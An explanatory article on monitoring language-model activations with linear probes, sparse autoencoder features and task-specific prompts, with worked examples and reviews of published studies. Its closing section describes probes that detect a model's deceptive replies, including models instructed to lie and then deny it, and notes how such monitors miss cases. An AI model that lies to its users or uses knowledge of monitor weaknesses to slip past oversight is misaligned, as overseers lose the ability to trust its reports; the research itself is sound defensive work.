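# Sparse autoencoder features and task-specific prompts for monitoring language model activations

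## What does it mean to monitor a language model's activations?

Monitoring a language model's activations means using the numbers the model computes while it processes text, called activations, to detect harmful, false or private content in that text, whereas a conventional monitor uses the text itself. A small classifier, called a probe, turns the activations into a score for the content in question. Researchers have proposed two additions to this design. One uses a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite the activations as a long list of mostly inactive features. The other asks the model a question about the text before the probe is applied. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, tested the two additions separately and together, and found that their gains are largely not additive.

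Much of the interest in probes comes from their low cost. AI companies monitor requests because training a model to refuse harmful ones does not work reliably enough. A second language model can do the monitoring, but if it is about as capable as the first, it may double the cost of every exchange. A probe costs less because it reuses numbers that the first model has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the probes Google now runs in user-facing versions of its Gemini model.

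### From text to activations

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and updates that vector in a series of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the two parts of each layer. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then transforms each token's vector separately. Both blocks add their output to the existing vector instead of replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel between all layers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one number for each token in its vocabulary.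 These numbers, called logits, determine each token's probability of coming next.

An activation is the vector h that the model computes for one token at one layer. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers, and each of its activations contains 4,096 numbers. A passage of 100 tokens therefore produces 3,200 activations, or about 13 million numbers. In the largest models, each activation contains tens of thousands of numbers.

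Attention reaches only backwards, so a token's activation can draw only on that token and the ones before it. In the passage "Bob punches Joe", the model computes the activation for "Bob" without any information about the punch. Only the final token's activation can reflect the entire input, so many probes use just that one. Others average the activations over all tokens, or learn how much weight to give each token (an attention probe).

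### The linear probe

The simplest probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function σ turns a sum of 0 into a probability of 0.5, 2 into 0.88 and −2 into 0.12. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far an activation lies along it. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares such probes to thermometers, because they take a measurement at some point in the network without changing it.

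The weights come from labelled examples. People, or another model, mark each training passage as positive (it contains the target content, y = 1) or negative (y = 0), and the frozen model processes all of them. Logistic regression then finds the w and b that minimize the total of −log p over the positives and −log(1 − p) over the negatives. A positive passage with p = 0.88 adds 0.13 to this loss, while one with p = 0.12 adds about 2.1, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most. The problem is convex, so fitting cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best.

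If some direction separates the positive and negative training examples perfectly, scaling up the weights always lowers the loss, so they grow without limit. The standard remedy is to add a penalty on large weights, multiplied by a constant that sets its strength. An L2 penalty, the sum of the squared weights, shrinks all the weights but leaves most of them in use. An L1 penalty, the sum of their absolute values, leaves only a few in use. It grows at the same rate however small a weight is, so a weight stays at exactly zero unless moving it would lower the loss by more than it raises the penalty. Researchers usually use L2 with raw activations and L1 with sparse features.

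### Measuring how well a monitor works

Suppose a monitor gives three violent passages the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless ones 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. If each violent passage is paired with each harmless one, the violent passage has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs, all except 0.4 and 0.5. The share of correctly ranked pairs, 8/9 or about 0.89, is the monitor's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and ranking every pair correctly gives 1.

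AUROC is convenient for comparing methods because it does not depend on a threshold, but a deployed monitor needs one to determine which scores trigger an action. With a threshold of 0.6, the monitor above flags two of the three violent passages and none of the harmless ones. Its recall, the share of violent passages it flags, is 67%, and its false-positive rate, the share of harmless passages it flags, is 0%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 raises recall to 100% and the false-positive rate to 33%.

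For a service with heavy traffic, the false-positive rate tends to be the limiting factor. A false-positive rate of one per cent on a million harmless messages produces 10,000 false alarms. Kramár and colleagues therefore choose the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of errors, with the most weight on false alarms from ordinary traffic. For such a service, recall at a fixed, low false-positive rate is often more informative than AUROC, because two monitors with the same AUROC can differ widely in recall at that rate.

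The choice of test data matters at least as much as the metric. An in-distribution test uses held-out passages from the same collection as the training data. An out-of-distribution test uses a different kind of passage. For instance, Tillman and Mossing trained probes on English passages and tested them on other languages, while Kramár and colleagues trained on short inputs and tested on long ones. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) created several such tests by translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. They call this covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change but the question stays the same.

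In-distribution and out-of-distribution test sets may differ in difficulty, and Tillman and Mossing sometimes measured a higher AUROC out of distribution. Comparing two monitors on the same out-of-distribution data is therefore more informative than comparing one monitor's AUROC across the two kinds of test set.

### Four monitors and one passage

Take "Bob punches Joe", an example from Tillman and Mossing, and the question of whether it contains violence.

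For the prompted answer, the operator adds the question to the passage, with an instruction to answer Yes or No. The score is the logit for Yes minus the logit for No. If the logits were 4.1 and 1.3, the score would be 2.8. This monitor needs no probe or labelled examples, but the model has to process the extra tokens of the question.

With a raw probe, the model processes the passage alone, without a question. The probe then computes a weighted sum of the values in the activation at the last token, using weights fitted beforehand on other violent and harmless passages. If the model was going to process the passage anyway, this sum is the only additional work.

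An SAE probe also works without the question. The sparse autoencoder converts the activation at every token into feature values. One feature might respond to physical assault and be most active at "punches". Max-pooling keeps each feature's highest value across all tokens, so the value at "punches" is kept even though the passage ends with "Joe". A logistic regression then computes the score from these pooled values.

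With the prompted probe, the model again processes both the passage and the question, and the probe reads the activation at the final token, just before the model would begin its answer. The probe's weights are fitted to activations from labelled passages with the same question attached. Its result can differ from the model's own Yes or No because the activation may contain information about violence that isn't reflected in the two logits.

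An operator can also apply the sparse autoencoder to activations that the model produced with the question in its input, and train a probe on the resulting features. This is a prompted SAE probe.

These designs have separate origins. Alain and Bengio developed linear probes on image classifiers to measure how useful each layer's output was for classification. In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou, Phan and colleagues placed a text inside a template beginning "Consider the amount of" some concept, and read the activation at the last token. They mostly worked without labels, using the direction along which differences between activations varied most. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers on sparse autoencoder features to detect prompts about biological weapons. Tillman and Mossing studied both prompts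 and sparse autoencoder features on a version of GPT-4o, replacing the label-free step of Zou and colleagues with logistic regression. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) examines whether a prompted probe benefits from the specific criterion in the instruction or would benefit equally from any instruction to classify.

### Why sparse features might help

Bricken and colleagues tentatively make two claims for sparse features. The first is that features make a monitor easier to interpret. A raw probe on the model described above is a list of 4,096 weights, and the individual coordinates have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would not change the model's behavior. A feature ideally stands for one concept. A person can find out what the monitor depends on by looking up the texts on which its heavily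 weighted features are active.

The second claim is that features make a monitor more robust to changed data. The argument for this starts with the number of coordinates in an activation. Suppose an operator has 200 labelled passages and activations of 4,096 numbers. If the activations are linearly independent, some w makes w · h equal exactly 1 for every positive passage and −1 for every negative one. These 200 conditions on 4,096 unknowns leave 3,896 dimensions of freedom. Such a w would exist even if the labels were random, so a perfect score on the training data is almost no evidence that a probe detects violence. Some of the separating directions track violence, and others track the passages' length, language or source website.

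A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to the target concept. In the synthetic data of Bricken and colleagues, for example, requests for academic formatting were correlated with harmless prompts. A probe that relies on such a pattern performs well only on data where the correlation holds.

Sparsity is one way to narrow the choice. In *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, Ng (2004) proved that when only a few of many inputs are relevant, the number of labelled examples needed with an L1 penalty grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant inputs, while with an L2 penalty it grows at least linearly in the worst case. In a simulation with 100 training examples and one relevant input, the L1 classifier's error stayed very low with as many as 1,000 inputs, while the L2 classifier's error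 climbed quickly towards 50%.

Ng's guarantee holds only if the concept lies on a few coordinates, and there is no reason to expect that in the raw residual stream. A sparse autoencoder is meant to supply such coordinates. The one that Tillman and Mossing trained has 512,000 features, but going from 4,096 inputs to 512,000 multiplies the logarithm of the number of inputs by only about 1.6. If one or two of those features stand for violence, an L1 probe has a fair chance of finding them from a modest number of labels. Kantamneni and colleagues expected the advantage to show when labels are few or the data distribution shifts, since an ordinary probe can find a good direction without a sparse autoencoder when data is plentiful and balanced.

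Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind stated the robustness argument most plainly in 2025, writing that a probe restricted to a few features should capture only the concepts most important to the task, whereas a dense probe can also learn subtle spurious correlations. They later became less confident in this argument, and it has gaps. Ng's theorem assumes that the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, so it supports the claim that sparse probes need fewer labels, but not the claim that they are more robust to shifted data. A feature for academic formatting is also just as sparse as a feature for violence, and an L1 penalty will select it if it predicts the labels. Finally, the argument requires the autoencoder to have learned a feature for the target concept.

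## How does a sparse autoencoder turn activations into features that a probe can use?

An activation with 4,096 numbers can have at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. A language model appears to represent many more concepts than that, including people, places, chemicals and tones of voice. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that each concept has its own direction but the directions are not quite at right angles. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to recover those directions from the activations alone.

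### Why a model can store more concepts than dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to compress five artificial concepts into two dimensions and then rebuild them. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

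Overlap causes interference, because an active concept looks like faint activity in every concept whose direction is close to its own. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so one active concept disturbs the reading of another by less than 2% of its own strength. If N equally strong concepts are active, their combined interference is roughly √(N/4096) times the strength of one concept, which is 12.5% for 64 concepts and 100% for 4,096. Interference therefore stays small only if most concepts are absent from any given token.

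The toy networks are far simpler than a language model, and Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how far their results generalize. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report suggestive evidence from a small language model, where a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Superposition would produce such a mixture, although it is not the only possible cause. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes a regime of the toy model in which directions already overlap and the network still leaves some concepts out, so no autoencoder could recover them.

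### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

*Towards Monosemanticity* treats each activation as a constant plus a weighted sum of feature directions, with most of the weights at zero. Even if the directions were known, finding the weights would mean solving for more unknowns than there are equations. The assumption that few weights are nonzero makes a solution possible, but finding the exact one is computationally intractable in general. A sparse autoencoder settles for a fast approximation. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard version, which in the notation used here is:

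a = W_enc (h − b_pre) + b_enc

f = ReLU(a)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_pre

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first two lines are the encoder. It compares the activation h with each feature's row of the matrix W_enc, which gives a list of pre-activations a. ReLU replaces negative pre-activations with zero, and the results f are the feature values. The decoder, in the third line, rebuilds the activation by adding the columns of W_dec, each multiplied by its feature's value. Each column is the direction of one feature. The vectors b_pre and b_enc are learned constants.

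Training adjusts all of these to minimize the loss over billions of activations. The first term of the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is an L1 penalty on the feature values, with strength λ. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use many features for every token. Training doesn't specify which concepts the features should represent, so a feature for physical assault exists only if it helps lower the loss. People label it "physical assault" after training.

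An autoencoder's width is its total number of features, and its L0 is the number of features active per token, usually given as an average. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with widths from 512 to 131,072 on activations of 512 numbers, and Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4 activations. Features can "die", meaning they stop activating during training, which wastes some of the width. In tests by Gao and colleagues, up to 90% of features died without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in their largest autoencoder by starting the encoder as a transposed copy of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct the remaining error.

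### ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU

The L1 penalty makes the values of active features too low, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose a single feature, with a direction of length 1, is present with true strength s. The loss (s − f)² + λf is lowest at f = s − λ/2, so the autoencoder underestimates every active value by λ/2. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) describes a second problem. When a concept is absent, its pre-activation is low but not always negative, and ReLU lets the small positive values through as false positives. Lowering the constant b_enc would remove them, but it would also lower the values of features that are present.

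Gao and colleagues replaced ReLU with TopK, which keeps the k largest pre-activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active features (L0) at k, so the loss doesn't need an L1 penalty, and the shrinkage that penalty causes disappears. But every token gets the same number of features, whether it is a comma or a technical term. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) instead limits the total number of active features across a batch of tokens, so some tokens use very few features and others many.

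The choice of k can greatly affect how many true features TopK recovers. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reports a synthetic experiment with 128 known features, in which TopK recovered 98.4% of them with k = 20 but only 23.4% with k = 50. A developer cannot run this check on a real language model because nobody has a list of its true features.

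JumpReLU uses a threshold θ instead of a quota:

JumpReLU(a) = a if a > θ, and 0 otherwise

Even a value just above the threshold passes through unchanged, so the function removes weak false positives without shrinking strong values. Rajamanoharan and colleagues learn a separate threshold for each feature and penalize the number of active features instead of the sum of their values. On the model Gemma 2 9B, their autoencoders rebuilt activations at least as accurately as TopK autoencoders with the same L0.

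For a monitor, the most useful difference between TopK and JumpReLU is that under TopK, whether a feature is active depends on the other features. A pre-activation of 1.5 counts as active if fewer than k other features have a higher one, so checking it requires computing every feature's pre-activation. Under JumpReLU, the check requires only that feature's row of W_enc, its constant and the threshold. With JumpReLU, a probe that uses 1,000 out of 512,000 features can therefore skip computing the other 511,000.

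Tillman and Mossing trained their autoencoder with TopK and switched to JumpReLU when they applied probes. They used one threshold for all features, set so that the average number of active features per token was the same as in training. Gao and colleagues had tested this kind of switch and found that reconstruction was as good as with TopK when fewer features were active than in training, but worse when more were. Tillman and Mossing's threshold is at the boundary between these two cases.

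### From feature values to a trained probe

Tillman and Mossing set k = 64, so about one in 8,000 of their 512,000 features is active at any token. They trained the autoencoder first on the GPT-4o base model's activations on 136 billion tokens of pre-training text, then on ChatGPT-4o's activations on 7.7 billion tokens of chat-formatted conversations. They added no data about harassment, violence or their other test topics, whereas Bricken and colleagues oversampled biology text in their 2024 work on bioweapons classifiers. Tillman and Mossing took activations from a layer 75% of the way through the model, which was roughly the best depth for probes both with and without a monitoring question.

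To build a probe, the researchers run every labelled passage through the model and encode the activation at each token with the sparse autoencoder. They then max-pool, keeping each feature's highest value across the passage: mᵢ = max over tokens t of fᵢ(t), where fᵢ(t) is the value of feature i at token t. This turns a passage of any length into one list of 512,000 numbers. With 64 active features per token, at most about 6,400 of them are nonzero for a passage of 100 tokens.

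Fitting a logistic regression to 512,000 inputs is slow, so they next discard most of the features. They rank each one by how much its average differs between the two classes in the training data:

dᵢ = | mean of mᵢ over positive passages − mean of mᵢ over negative passages |

They keep the Q features with the largest dᵢ and fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to them. The ranking comes from Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues' *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), which used it to narrow down individual neurons. It has become a common method, also used by Kantamneni and colleagues and in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026).

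The ranking is crude, partly because features are not all on the same scale, as Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) point out in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. One feature might average 20 on violent passages and 19 on harmless ones, but vary widely within both groups. Its difference of 1 would rank it above a feature that is always 0.8 on violent passages and always 0 on harmless ones, although the second feature separates the classes perfectly. The ranking also scores each feature separately, so it can select several near-duplicates. These flaws matter most when Q is small. According to Tyagi and Heimersheim, Kantamneni and colleagues found that normalizing the features helped when they used fewer than 32, and that the simple version without normalization was good enough for 32 or more.

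Tillman and Mossing found that Q = 1,000 was roughly optimal at every training set size, though the exact number made little difference. With the most training data, a harassment probe was competitive with just 10 features, which a person could read through in a few minutes. This is one of the more encouraging results for interpretable monitors, but it covers only one category and depends on having plenty of labels to rank the features.

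They also saw no difference in performance between L1 and L2 penalties, even though L1 should have done better according to the argument from sparsity. The reason may be that the ranking had already removed 99.8% of the features before the penalty was applied.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a model's activations have three numbers each, and an autoencoder has found five features in them. The encoder's row for personal names is (0.8, −0.6, 0), its row for physical assault is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and its row for sport is (0, 0, 1). The row for food points in the opposite direction to the row for names, and the row for weather points in the opposite direction to the row for sport. The learned constants are all zero, the threshold is 1, and the decoder uses the same directions as the encoder.

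The passage is "Bob punches Joe", and its three activations are (2.4, −1.8, 0.2), (2.0, 3.5, 1.5) and (2.3, −1.1, −0.2). The pre-activation for assault at "punches" is 0.6 × 2.0 + 0.8 × 3.5 + 0 × 1.5 = 4.0. The first three rows of the table give all fifteen pre-activations. The fourth row gives the highest value in each column after thresholding. The last three rows give pooled averages from an imaginary training set.

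| | Names | Assault | Sport | Food | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bob" | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | −3.0 | −0.2 |
| "punches" | −0.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| "Joe" | 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −2.5 | 0.2 |
| Max-pooled value | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean over violent passages | 2.0 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Mean over harmless passages | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Absolute difference | 0.2 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

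At "punches", two features pass the threshold. The decoder rebuilds the activation as 4.0 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1.5 × (0, 0, 1) = (2.4, 3.2, 1.5). The true activation is (2.0, 3.5, 1.5), so the squared error is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. The error comes from the food feature, which had a pre-activation of 0.5 because punch is also a drink. ReLU would have kept this feature, but it fell below the threshold.

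With Q = 2, the ranking selects the assault and sport features. The names feature is strongly active in this passage, but it is about as common in harmless passages as in violent ones, so the ranking drops it. Suppose that logistic regression then gives assault a weight of 1.5, sport a weight of −1 and the constant a value of −2.5. The weighted sum is 1.5 × 4.0 − 1 × 1.5 − 2.5 = 2, which the sigmoid function converts to a probability of 0.88. The probe flags the passage as violent, although the sport feature lowers the probability because the passage could describe a boxing match.

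TopK with k = 1 would have kept the assault feature at "punches" and dropped the sport feature, raising the probability to 0.97. Using only the features active at the last token, "Joe", would have changed the result even more. Neither assault nor sport passes the threshold there, so the probe could not distinguish this passage from one in which nobody is hurt.

### Why max-pooling suits features and not raw coordinates

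A feature is zero when its concept is absent and high when the concept is clearly present, so its maximum over a passage indicates whether the concept appears anywhere and how strongly. A coordinate of the residual stream can't be interpreted this way, because its negative values can carry as much information as its positive ones, and rotating the residual stream would change its maximum.

Pooling the raw coordinates in the example gives (2.4, 3.5, 1.5), with the first number from "Bob" and the other two from "punches". No token has this activation. Its reading for names is 0.8 × 2.4 − 0.6 × 3.5 = −0.18, so names go undetected even though two of the three tokens are names. Its reading for assault is 4.24, which is higher than for any of the tokens.

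Experimental results support this reasoning. Tillman and Mossing found that max-pooling substantially improved probes on features but made probes on raw activations worse. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that pooling raw coordinates works poorly, and criticized Bricken and colleagues for using it as the baseline for their feature classifiers. Comparing pooled features with pooled raw coordinates therefore exaggerates what the autoencoder contributes.

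A fairer way to pool without an autoencoder is to apply a raw probe at every token and keep the highest score. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested this with directions fitted at the last token. Pooling this way did worse than reading only the last token in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 AUROC on truthfulness. But those directions had not been fitted to tokens in the middle of a text, so a raw probe trained for pooling, such as an attention probe, might do better.

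Tillman and Mossing also max-pooled the pre-activations without applying the threshold, and the resulting probes did just as well. This is to be expected because JumpReLU never reverses the order of two values, so applying the threshold before or after taking the maximum gives the same result. The two kinds of probe receive different values only for features that stay below the threshold at every token. In the example, those are food (0.5 instead of 0) and weather (0.2 instead of 0). The gain in accuracy seems to come mostly from pooling along the autoencoder's directions rather than from setting small values to zero.

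### When max-pooling hurts

Max-pooling discards how often a feature was active, where, and which other features were active with it. The maximum also tends to grow with the length of the passage. If a feature fires by mistake on one token in 1,000, it will do so at least once in about 1% of passages of 10 tokens, but in 63% of passages of 1,000 tokens. Bricken and colleagues estimate that max-pooling gives a classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt as the last token does, and they suspect that the extra features let the classifier overfit. In their tests, max-pooling worked better on synthetic prompts, while the last token worked better on prompts written by people.

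Averaging a feature over a text is less sensitive to a single stray token than taking its maximum. In *AbsTopK* (2025), the average did slightly better than the maximum across 35 tasks, which included recognizing languages and topics. Nearly every token in a text gives evidence of its language, but one violent sentence in a long conversation would barely change the average, so the maximum is probably still the better default for monitoring rare harmful content.

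Tillman and Mossing found a clear exception to that default when classifying movie reviews as positive or negative. With few training examples, the max-pooled SAE probe did worse than probes on the last token. They hypothesize that the last token already summarizes the sentiment and the other tokens mostly add noise. A review that praises the cast and then condemns the film would activate features for both praise and criticism, and max-pooling would keep both without indicating the overall verdict.

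The SAE probe did better on the last token alone than with max-pooling, and using pre-activations at the last token made it competitive with the raw probe. At a single token, all but about 64 of the 512,000 SAE values are zero, so any information in the small values is lost. Kantamneni and colleagues, who also worked mainly with the last token, found that autoencoders with a higher L0 (more nonzero values per token) made better probes, while width hardly mattered. Pre-activations avoid the loss, but at a single token each one is only a weighted sum of the numbers in h, plus a constant. A logistic regression on them is therefore a linear probe on the raw activation, limited to combinations of the encoder's selected directions.

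## How does a question in the prompt change what a probe can read?

In "Bob punches Joe", the violent word is "punches", but a raw probe reads the activation at "Joe". The model computes that activation to predict the next token, which doesn't require determining whether the passage is violent. If an operator adds the question "Does the passage contain violence?", attention at every layer can bring information from "punches" into the activations at the question's tokens. At the final token the model has to choose between Yes and No, so the information that determines its answer must reach that position, where a linear probe can read it.

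A question placed after the passage doesn't change the passage's own activations, because tokens cannot attend to later tokens. It adds new activations, which the model computes with access to both the passage and the question. Tillman and Mossing suspect that the model has already condensed the relevant information at a few tokens within the passage, and that the question makes it collect these summaries at the end of the prompt. They cite Tigges and colleagues, who found in 2023 that language models summarize sentiment at punctuation marks and certain nouns. This remains a hypothesis because Tillman and Mossing measured how well their probes classified passages but did not trace which tokens the information came from.

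A question could also lead the model to retrieve knowledge that the passage's activations do not contain. For example, if a passage names an obscure chemical without mentioning its use, the model might recall that it is a precursor to a nerve agent only when a question makes that relevant. A probe on the passage alone could not detect this knowledge. Tillman and Mossing raise this possibility but doubt that it mattered in their tests, because max-pooled sparse autoencoder features, which can only collect what is already in the activations, performed about as well given enough labels.

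*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* found that a raw probe usually does better at the last token than with scores pooled over all tokens, even without a question in the prompt. A question makes the last token more useful because representing the target concept there helps the model answer.

### Two templates and what they cost

Tillman and Mossing wrote two templates. The first begins with a request to evaluate whether the following passage contains violence and to answer Yes or No, and it repeats the question after the passage. The second puts both the request and the question after the passage. Both templates end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn.

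If the monitored text is a conversation, it is converted to plain text with the labels "User:" and "Assistant:", then pasted into a single user message. The model therefore processes the conversation as quoted material rather than as an exchange it is taking part in.

Putting the question only after the passage improved the probe almost as much as putting it first, even though the passage's tokens can draw on the question only when it comes first. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from what the model computes after the passage. Tillman and Mossing used the template with the question at the end for their main results, and noted that a question at the beginning would have improved those results slightly.

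The order makes a large difference to the cost of monitoring several categories. Let N be the number of categories, P the length of the passage and Q the length of each question, both in tokens. The model has to process:

question first: N × (P + Q)

question last: P + N × Q

With 20 categories, a passage of 1,000 tokens and questions of 30 tokens, that is 20 × 1,030 = 20,600 tokens if the question comes first, and 1,000 + 600 = 1,600 if it comes last. The second figure is lower because the model can process the passage once, store the intermediate results that its attention blocks need, and reuse them for all 20 questions. With the question first, the passage's activations differ from one category to the next, so the model has to start again each time. For a single category, the two orders cost the same. (These counts leave out the extra work of attending back to the passage, which every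 question token also does.)

Both totals are in addition to the original conversation, in which the model already processed the same 1,000 tokens. Converting the conversation to quoted text changes the input, so the stored results can't be reused. If an operator added the questions directly to the live conversation, the model could in principle reuse those results and process only the 600 question tokens.

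### Linear Artificial Tomography

Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT), which Tillman and Mossing adapted from Zou and colleagues, depends on the question even more than a prompted probe does. LAT finds its direction without labels, so only the question links that direction to the target concept.

The operator starts with texts that contain different amounts of the concept, and 5 to 128 texts are typically enough. Each text goes into a template that asks the model to consider the amount of a concept such as violence in the text and ends with "The amount of violence is". The operator saves the activation hᵢ at the last token, just before the model would name an amount. Zou and colleagues found that the token naming the concept also worked well in the middle layers.

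The next step is to subtract these activations from one another in pairs, giving differences d = hᵢ − hⱼ. Subtraction removes whatever all the activations have in common, including much of the template's own contribution. Principal component analysis then finds the direction v, of length 1, along which the differences vary most:

v = the unit vector that maximizes Σ (v · d)²

The score for a new text is v · h, where h is its activation in the same template.

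The template can change which direction principal component analysis finds. Suppose that activations have two numbers, one tracking violence and the other formality, and that the two properties are independent and equally common. Without the template, violent and harmless texts differ by 1 in the first number, while formal and informal texts differ by 3 in the second, so the first principal component is the formality direction. If the template increases the violence difference to 4 and leaves the formality difference at 3, the first component is the violence direction. A logistic regression with labels could find the violence direction in both cases.

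LAT still needs a few labels in practice. The directions v and −v fit the differences equally well, so someone has to determine which one corresponds to "violent". Zou and colleagues also used labels to choose the layer.

Zou and colleagues tested LAT with three sizes of Llama 2 Chat on TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions. Choosing the answer the model gave the highest probability was accurate 32.3% of the time on average. LAT averaged between 56.8% and 60.7%, depending on the texts used to find the direction. They concluded that the models often had an internal concept of the truth that their answers did not reflect.

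Tillman and Mossing did not find this advantage on GPT-4o. They used their own template, with text on both sides of the passage, and took differences between all pairs of training examples. LAT was competitive with the prompted probe in some tests with few labels, but its performance levelled off below that of the model's own Yes or No answer. Using only differences between examples of opposite classes, which requires labels, helped little or not at all. LAT needs a prompt anyway, so an operator could use the model's answer instead.

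Tillman and Mossing suggest that the reason is GPT-4o's greater capability. The choice of baseline may matter too. Zou and colleagues also asked Llama 2 how truthful each answer was, using seven verbal ratings. This is closer to a prompted answer than comparing the probabilities of the choices. It raised the average from 32.3% to 47.2% and removed about half of LAT's lead. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the ratings did slightly better than LAT did with one of its three sets of texts.

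### What a probe adds to the model's own answer

Training a probe may still be worthwhile even if the prompted answer can outperform LAT. Amini and Ciaramita (2023) argued in *In-Context Probing* that a model can have the right information but lose it when putting a verdict into words. They gave FLAN-T5 models with 80 million to 11 billion parameters an instruction and an input, then compared the label the model wrote with the prediction of a probe on its activations. They wrote five versions of the instruction for each of three tasks, which were recognizing paraphrased medical questions, checking claims about climate change, and detecting hate speech in tweets.

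On the climate task, small changes in wording brought the largest model's written answers close to chance but barely changed the probe's performance. The smaller models' written answers were usually little better than chance, but probes on those models performed about as well as the written answers of larger ones. The probes used about 170 labelled examples, while the prompts for written answers included an average of three, but 40 labelled examples were enough to make the probes competitive. The probes also summed the activations over all tokens, so these results support probing after an instruction but don't specifically support probing the last token.

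For GPT-4o, too, labelled examples were more useful for training a probe than in the prompt. Tillman and Mossing added 1 to 32 labelled examples to the prompt and saw no improvement. On harassment and violence, more examples tended to make the answers worse, perhaps because each was hundreds of tokens long. A prompted probe improved with more labels and eventually outperformed the prompted answer. The gain was especially clear in detecting the model's false answers to obscure factual questions.

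A second classifier, trained on the probe's output and the difference between the Yes and No logits, did not substantially outperform the better of those two inputs alone. An operator with enough labels to train a good prompted probe therefore has little reason to keep the model's answer as a second signal.

### Questions about the model's own reply

The monitored text can also be the model's own reply. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues let a model reply, asked it a follow-up question about that reply, and applied a probe to the resulting activations. According to Tillman and Mossing, this method performed strongly and often outperformed text-only detectors.

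The best-known result from that work is for a different probe, which reads the reply without a follow-up question. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, traced this result to an error in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected the error, the probe caught 73.2%.

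Earlier follow-up probes were usually trained on data without the follow-up question. Cooney and colleagues included it. They asked models which country a famous city is in, with instructions to answer honestly, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. They then asked "Did you lie in the last message" and told the models to answer only yes or no. They trained the probe on the activation at the answer token. In the training data, "no" follows both honest replies and lies that the model denies, so the probe cannot succeed by copying the answer.

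They also tried two other questions, one asking whether the reply was honest and one asking whether it was truthful. Across the models they tested, the median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest replies) was 0.82 with "did you lie" and 0.79 with each alternative. The ranking of the wordings varied from model to model, so there is little reason here to prefer one.

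In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) found that the wording of a follow-up question can affect a probe much more in small models than in larger ones. They fill in the answer to the question, once as "Yes" and once as "No", and take the difference between the probe's two scores, which cancels any bias that affects both versions equally. In one set of tests, they compared three questions about whether the model had departed from the user's instructions. Changing the question moved a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on a Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion parameters, but by at most 0.06 on Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion or more.

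In other model families, total size does not reliably predict how much the question's wording matters. Nemotron-3 Super has 120 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them for each token, yet the wording still changed AUROC by up to 0.12. An operator should therefore test several wordings on the model in question, particularly if it is small or uses few of its parameters for each token.

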